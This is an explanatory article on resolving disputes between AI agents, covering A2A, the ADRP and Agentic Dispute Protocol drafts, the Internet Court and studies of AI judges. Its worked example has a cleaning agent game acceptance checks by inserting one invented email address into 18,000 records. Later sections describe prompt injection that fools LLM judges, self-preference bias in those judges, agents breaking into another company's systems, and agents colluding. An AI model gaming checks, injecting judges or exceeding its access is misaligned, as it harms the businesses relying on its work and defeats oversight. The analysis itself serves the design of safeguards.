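Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later, with Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon's cloud division among the founding organisations. IBM merged a competing protocol into it that August, and the first stable version followed in March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers. By April more than 150 organisations supported it, the Linux Foundation reported in *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026).

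On 17 August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a more specialised body within the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation also hosts the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI applications to tools and data (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). A technical steering committee oversees A2A. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, which predates the move, gave listed participating organisations the right to appoint the committee's first members.

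An agent that accepts work publishes an agent card, a file at a standard web address. The card lists the agent's name, skills and network addresses, and the kind of credentials it requires. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the agent to check credentials on every request, but companies have to issue them outside the protocol. The client should check the agent server's security certificate. The agent's provider can also sign the card so that clients can detect tampering.

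These checks establish which systems are talking to each other. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the checks don't establish who is legally responsible for an agent or whether anyone validly authorized it to make a deal.

A2A calls each piece of work a task. A task can be submitted, in progress, waiting for more information or waiting for authorisation. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Once it has ended, the agent refuses further messages about it, so a client that disputes the outcome has to open a new task.

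### One task from request to failure

Suppose a retailer has a file of 50,000 customer records with misspelt names, missing email addresses and dates in several formats. The retailer's agent finds another company's data-cleaning agent and asks it to clean the file.

| Step | What A2A records |
|---|---|
| The retailer's agent reads the cleaning agent's card | Nothing, because no task exists yet |
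| It sends the file and instructions with its credentials | A task number and the state "submitted" |
| The cleaning agent starts work | "Working" |
| The cleaning agent asks which date format to use | "Input required", with the question attached |
| The retailer's agent answers under the same task number | "Working" again |
| The cleaning agent meets a column it cannot read and stops | "Failed", with any explanation the agent chooses to give |

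The explanation is optional, so the record may contain little more than the word "failed". The record also leaves out which model the cleaning agent used, what it tried and why it stopped, because the protocol's designers wanted agents to work together without revealing their memory, tools or plans.

The cleaning company keeps the official history of the task and decides which messages to store in it. The A2A Project warns clients not to rely on this history unless the companies have agreed otherwise. The cleaning company can also delete a finished task, and the retailer's agent would then get a "task not found" error. The retailer should therefore keep its own copy of every message. The retailer can ask to cancel a task in progress, but the protocol doesn't guarantee that the cleaning company's agent will stop.

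Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the data that agents exchange under version 1 of the protocol, has no field for a dispute, compensation or an emergency contact. The card's provider entry holds only an organisation's name and web address. If the cleaning agent started damaging the retailer's records at 3 a.m., the retailer's staff would have to search a website for somebody to call. Operators of internet networks, by contrast, have long published contact details for such problems.

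Companies could add an emergency telephone number and a dispute clause without changing the A2A protocol. A2A supports extensions, and an agent can mark an extension as required and refuse clients that don't support it. An industry group could write an extension that contains both the number and the clause.

A2A's record would be even less useful if the cleaning agent had finished and returned a useless file, because the task's state would be "completed", the same as after perfect work.

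### Proof of delivery does not settle the dispute

The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol addresses this problem. Ben Stone of the company SwarmSync.AI published the current version, *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), on 4 September 2026. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Stone submitted it as an individual, and the IETF has not endorsed it.

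AI agents did much of the design. Stone credits a brainstorming session on 25 April 2026 in which nine agents developed and criticised ideas. The first version of the draft is dated the same day.

The protocol relies on software that records each action an agent takes. Every entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry would break the chain. Stone argues that earlier designs wrongly treated a valid chain as proof that the agent had fulfilled the contract. The chain can show that the cleaning agent opened the file, changed 18,000 records and returned it, but not that it made the changes well. He cites data from Kleros, an online arbitration service, in which about 40% of cases depended on an ambiguous specification rather than on whether somebody had acted.

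The protocol has five layers:

1. The arbitration mandate is a signed record of how a principal agrees to settle disputes. The principal signs it before deploying the agent. It names a pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees, and the principal can't change it for deals already under way. It is meant to work with the mandates of the payment protocol AP2, but it is not part of AP2, and the draft still uses the names of AP2's older mandates.

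2. The override layer lets a ruling replace the effect of a delivery record without changing the record itself. The arbitrator signs a new entry that points to the old one. If there are several valid rulings, the latest counts.

3. The resolution layer separates disputes that a program can settle from disputes about meaning. A program can check whether somebody broke the chain of records, whether the agent exceeded its mandate, or whether its authority had expired. Arbitrators decide whether the work was good enough, what an ambiguous specification meant, and whether work that meets the specification is unfit for its purpose.

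4. The routing layer assigns disputes to AI or human arbitrators, mainly by value. The cheapest kind of transaction settles immediately and allows no disputes.

5. The precedent layer stores rulings. Arbitrators must look up earlier rulings on similar mandates and either follow them or explain why the new case differs. Stone leaves the search tools for a later version.

The routing rules give these terms:

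| | Usually up to $1,000 | Above $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to file | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Filing fee | 10% of the price, from $1 to $100 | 10% of the price, from $50 to $1,000 |
| Who decides | AI panel | Human panel, with optional legal review |
| Ruling due | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 48 hours |

Meanwhile a payment company such as Stripe holds the money in escrow. The arbitrators can release it to the seller, refund it to the buyer or split it.

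Only principals can file a claim. An agent can warn its principal that something looks wrong, but the warning expires if the principal doesn't act on it in time (72 hours for smaller disputes). Letting only principals file is sensible because they pay the fee and bear the result. It also prevents a faulty agent from filing thousands of claims in an afternoon. The drawback is that a person has to read the warnings, though a principal can appoint a lawyer or compliance team to file on its behalf.

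The draft is not ready for use. Stone includes a program that anyone can use to check a ruling. It confirms that the records are intact and that a trusted registry had approved the arbitrator at the time of signing. But it doesn't confirm that the case went to that arbitrator or that a majority of the panel agreed, so a single approved arbitrator could sign a ruling in someone else's case. The program also requires an arbitrator's signature even for disputes that are supposed to need no arbitrator. Both errors look easy to fix.

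### An earlier draft lets agents file claims

In October 2025 V. Kotecha of the company Consulate published a similar proposal, *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025). It was also an individual submission without the IETF's endorsement, and that version expired in April 2026.

Under this protocol, one company's agent files a claim with a dispute service, which notifies the other company's agent. Both submit signed evidence, and a panel of people, AI systems or both issues an award. The service publishes each award as data a program can execute and as a document people can read, and keeps a chain of records for the whole case. In the draft's example, a vendor's agent claims $5,000 because responses took longer than the 200 milliseconds the contract allowed.

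Letting agents file claims makes the process faster, but the responding agent can also admit liability. A manipulated agent could concede a $5,000 claim before anyone at its company had read it. If an agent doesn't respond, the service can rule against its company by default. Stone's rule that principals must file protects the company bringing a claim. A similar rule for admissions would protect the responding company.

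Kotecha gives the parties a wider choice of methods: mediation, binding arbitration or expert determination, in which an expert establishes the facts and applies a formula from the contract. Expert determination suits the slow-response claim well because it depends on measurements. It would suit the dispute over the retailer's useless file less well unless the contract defined what makes a file useful.

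### The Internet Court

The GenLayer Foundation leads the Internet Court. The other companies behind it include the cryptocurrency exchange OKX and the blockchain software developer Matter Labs. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) describes the court as an open standard that joins existing protocols. Two agents could negotiate through A2A, pay through the stablecoin protocol x402 with the money held in escrow, and take any dispute to GenLayer. The Sociable discloses a business link to a company in the story.

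Heurist (2026), a directory of tools for agents, describes an early version from March. The parties write down a statement, guidelines for judging it and the kinds of evidence they will accept. For example, the retailer and the cleaning company could use the statement "The file is fit for emailing our customers." If they later agree on whether the statement is true, the contract settles at once. Otherwise, they submit evidence, and an AI jury answers "party A", "party B" or "undetermined". The parties would need to agree beforehand who gets the money if the jury answers "undetermined".

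The jury consists of validators, computers that each consult a language model. TokenPost's *GenLayer Introduces AI-Powered Blockchain Court for On-Chain Dispute Resolution* reports that the network has 1,000 validators, which can use models from different developers. In GenLayer's design, one validator proposes an answer and a group of others votes on whether to accept it. Parties can appeal difficult cases to bigger juries, according to Welcome to the Jungle, a jobs site.

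There is little evidence of real use. The March version ran on a test network, where tokens have no real value, and the launch coverage mentions no decided cases. The coverage's example of an agent already using part of the system is Osobot, which writes code, runs a newsroom and judges hackathons.

The court's supporters mainly cite its speed. According to The Sociable, an American civil dispute takes 344 days on average, and David Riudor, who runs the GenLayer Foundation, says that "agents will disagree at machine speed." But the parties to a dispute are companies, and most companies can wait a few days for a decision in an $800 dispute. Cost is a better argument, because a company would rarely take a dispute that small to a human judge.

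The American Arbitration Association has taken a more cautious approach. In November 2025 its AAA-ICDR introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes in which the parties agree to a decision based only on documents. The AI analyses the documents and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before issuing a decision. Human review makes the award much easier to defend in court, but it costs money, and a busy reviewer may approve a plausible draft without checking the evidence.

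### A file that passes every check and is useless

Suppose the retailer wants the cleaned file for an email campaign and agrees to pay $800. Under Stone's protocol, the order contains acceptance criteria that a program can check. The retailer requires every column to be filled, every date to have the same format and every email address to look valid.

The cleaning agent finds 18,000 records without an email address and enters the same invented address in each. It delivers the file on Monday at 10 a.m. The file passes all the checks, and A2A records the task as completed. If the retailer says nothing by 10 a.m. on Thursday, the money goes to the cleaning company.

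On Wednesday an employee notices the repeated address. The retailer pays the $80 filing fee and claims that the file is unfit for its purpose. Stone's draft has two incompatible rules for this claim. In one section, he says that claims that work is unfit for its purpose despite meeting the formal requirements must go to arbitrators. In another, he says that a dispute resolves automatically if the delivery passed every check.

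If the second instruction applies, the program pays the cleaning company $800 and the retailer could lose its filing fee. That would contradict the protocol's central claim, because a passed check would count as a fulfilled contract. The first instruction should therefore apply, and the case should go to an AI panel, which has four hours to decide.

The cleaning company would argue that it did what the criteria required. The retailer also made the job impossible to do honestly by requiring an address in every record and supplying none for 18,000 of them. The retailer would reply that no reasonable person invents customer details to fill a column, and that its agent had explained the purpose of the file. To prove the second point, it would need the original message, which the cleaning company may not have kept.

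The retailer has the better case, because an honest agent would have asked what to do about the missing addresses, and A2A has a task state for that. But a panel might split the money. In Stone's example, an agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, when its principal wanted Portland, Oregon, and the mandate didn't specify the state. The panel returns $175 to the buyer and gives the hotel $75. A similar split would return $560 to the retailer, which would lose half of its filing fee.

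The hotel ruling is hard to justify. The hotel provided the room that the agent booked, yet it loses 70% of the price, and the company that operated the confused agent pays nothing. Card chargebacks have the same weakness.

The retailer could pay $120 to appeal. Five new arbitrators would hear the case, at least four would have to agree, and their ruling would be final.

Even a full refund might not cover the retailer's losses. If the retailer had already sent the campaign and its email provider had suspended its account over the undeliverable messages, it could lose far more than $800 in sales. The panel can only divide the money in escrow, so the retailer would have to claim the rest elsewhere.

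More checks would help, but an agent can satisfy almost any check it can see. A limit on repeated addresses would have caught this trick, but the agent could have invented 18,000 different addresses instead. The retailer could take a few hundred records whose correct details it knows, blank out some of those details in the copy it sends, and compare what the agent returns with the originals. It could also mark the order as needing human review, which Stone allows.

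Many companies may not write good criteria. One of the AI agents that helped design the protocol guessed there was a 35–45% chance that a typical mandate would have sufficient criteria, and another guessed 25%. To address this, Stone requires a tool that turns plain English into checks and proposes a 90-day trial in which nobody relies on the results.

The process is at least cheap enough to use. If the retailer could lose its whole $80 fee, filing makes sense whenever its chance of a full refund exceeds about 9% (80/880), not counting staff time. By comparison, the hotel in the $180 card dispute needed a 74% chance.

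### Would a court enforce the ruling?

Under the Federal Arbitration Act, American courts generally enforce a written agreement to arbitrate as they would any other contract. They can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, evident partiality or a decision outside the arbitrator's powers, and an ordinary mistake about the facts is not one of them. If courts accept language models as arbitrators, the losing side will therefore be bound by most of the models' mistakes.

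It is uncertain whether courts will enforce an AI panel's award. The Federal Arbitration Act does not expressly require a human arbitrator, but Congress passed it in 1925 and had no reason to consider the question. French law requires the arbitrator in a domestic case to be a natural person, so an AI panel's award would probably fail there. Stone limits his protocol to disputes between businesses in the United States. He tells companies to get a legal opinion and forbids them to present compliance with the protocol as a guarantee that a court will compel arbitration.

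Kotecha, who is less careful, promises legally enforceable outcomes and cites a "Federal Dispute Act", which does not exist. Expert determination may nonetheless be an easier way than arbitration to use AI systems in resolving disputes. Two companies can agree in an ordinary contract to accept a program's measurement of response times, and a court can enforce that promise without deciding whether the program is an arbitrator.

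A court must also be satisfied that both sides agreed to the same terms. Each principal signs its own arbitration mandate, and the two mandates could specify different governing laws or different outcomes if the panel misses its deadline. Stone's draft has no rule for choosing between them. A marketplace could avoid the problem by having everyone sign the same terms.

Escrow lets the winner collect the money without asking a court to enforce the ruling. The loser would have to sue to get it back, which few companies would do for $800. As a result, a cheap ruling is effective even if it is legally doubtful, but courts may rarely examine how well AI arbitrators work.

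### How well AI judges decide

In *Judge AI* (2025), the legal scholars Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and which side precedent favoured. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. In a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-5 made no legal errors in deciding which state's law governed a car accident, and did better than federal judges.

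These results support using AI for disputes about clear rules, such as whether a delivery was late. They are less reassuring for the retailer, because a judge that follows written rules closely may conclude that a file that passed every check was good enough. The experiments also supplied a fixed set of facts, whereas in a real dispute each company chooses its own evidence and may falsify it.

Supporters of AI courts reply that a panel is more reliable than a single judge. This is true of a panel of three judges who err independently and are each right 80% of the time. Their majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, so the panel's accuracy is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%.

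However, language models often make the same mistakes. Suppose every model gets the same one case in ten wrong and errs independently on the rest. If each model is still right 80% of the time overall, adding judges helps much less than it would if all their errors were independent.

| Number of judges | Independent errors | One case in ten misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
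| 5 | 94% | 89% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 90% |

A bigger jury on appeal can correct an unlucky draw of judges but not a mistake all the judges share. Using models from several developers or including a person should reduce shared mistakes. Kotecha recommends mixed panels, and the sample award in his draft has two AI judges and one human. Stone uses only AI for most disputes up to $1,000, but proposes that a separate panel recheck a random sample of rulings.

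### Manipulated judges and judges with a stake

A party can also try to manipulate an AI judge by prompt injection, for example by hiding text in the returned file that tells the judge to rule in its favour. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that even meaningless text can work. Language models asked to grade answers against a correct solution often accepted an "answer" that was only a colon or an empty opening phrase such as "Thought process:". The study tested the models on exercises, not contracts. The researchers also trained a model that mostly resisted these tricks, but people who stand to win money will look for new ones.

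Stone's security section covers colluding arbitrators, false timestamps and companies that harass others with repeated claims, but not instructions hidden in evidence. A court could reduce that risk by having ordinary software extract the relevant facts, such as the number of repeated addresses, and showing the judges only those. This works for a table of customer records but less well for a dispute over the quality of a written report.

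The judge may also run on the same model as one party's agent. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models tended to rate their own summaries above those written by others, even when people considered them equally good. A judge might therefore find the cleaning agent's work or explanations more convincing because they resemble what the judge would have written.

Stone selects arbitrators at random, so neither party can choose a friendly one, and recommends a pool with models from several developers. But the protocol doesn't exclude arbitrators that run on the same model as one of the parties. If a third of the pool runs on the cleaning agent's model, those arbitrators will form a majority on about 26% of three-member panels. SwarmSync.AI also chooses who enters the pool, so the parties have to trust the protocol's author.

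Kotecha would let parties challenge a judge for bias, and recommends publishing regular audits. The sample audit measures bias by gender, organisation size and claim amount, but not whether the judge favours agents that run on the same model as the judge. An auditor could test for this by presenting the same dispute many times and changing only the model behind one party's work.

A simple rule would exclude any judge that shares a model with either party, but the court would first have to know which models the agents use. An A2A card has no field for this, and a company may regard its choice of model as a trade secret. The court could ask both companies to tell only the official who selects the panel. The exclusions might leave few capable models to choose from, which is a good reason to keep human arbitrators available for small disputes too.

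### People who never agreed to arbitrate

Arbitration depends on consent. If the cleaning agent had put the retailer's file on a public website, the panel could not have ordered compensation for the 50,000 customers or prevented them from suing, because they never signed an arbitration mandate with the cleaning company. In Stone's protocol the parties are always the two principals, and no one else can join.

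Some of the most serious conflicts between agents involve parties who never agreed on how to settle disputes. Hugging Face had no deal with OpenAI's test agents when those agents broke into its systems, so no mandate named an arbitrator and no payment was held in escrow. When sellers' agents collude, the overcharged customers have usually agreed to nothing beyond the purchase.

A stranger harmed by an agent may first have to find out whom to sue. Blycha and colleagues propose an independent registry that links every agent to at least one legally identified person or company. Organisations could then refuse to deal with unregistered agents. The registry would help the customers if the cleaning agent was registered, but an agent that breaks in with stolen credentials would bypass the registration check, so its victim would still have to trace it.

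Companies could extend consent somewhat by agreeing in advance to arbitrate claims from anyone their agents harm. A marketplace or cloud host could make this a condition of running an agent on its systems, and insurers could require a fund to pay the awards. An injured outsider would then have a cheap procedure, but should remain free to go to court instead, because the companies would have chosen the arbitrators.
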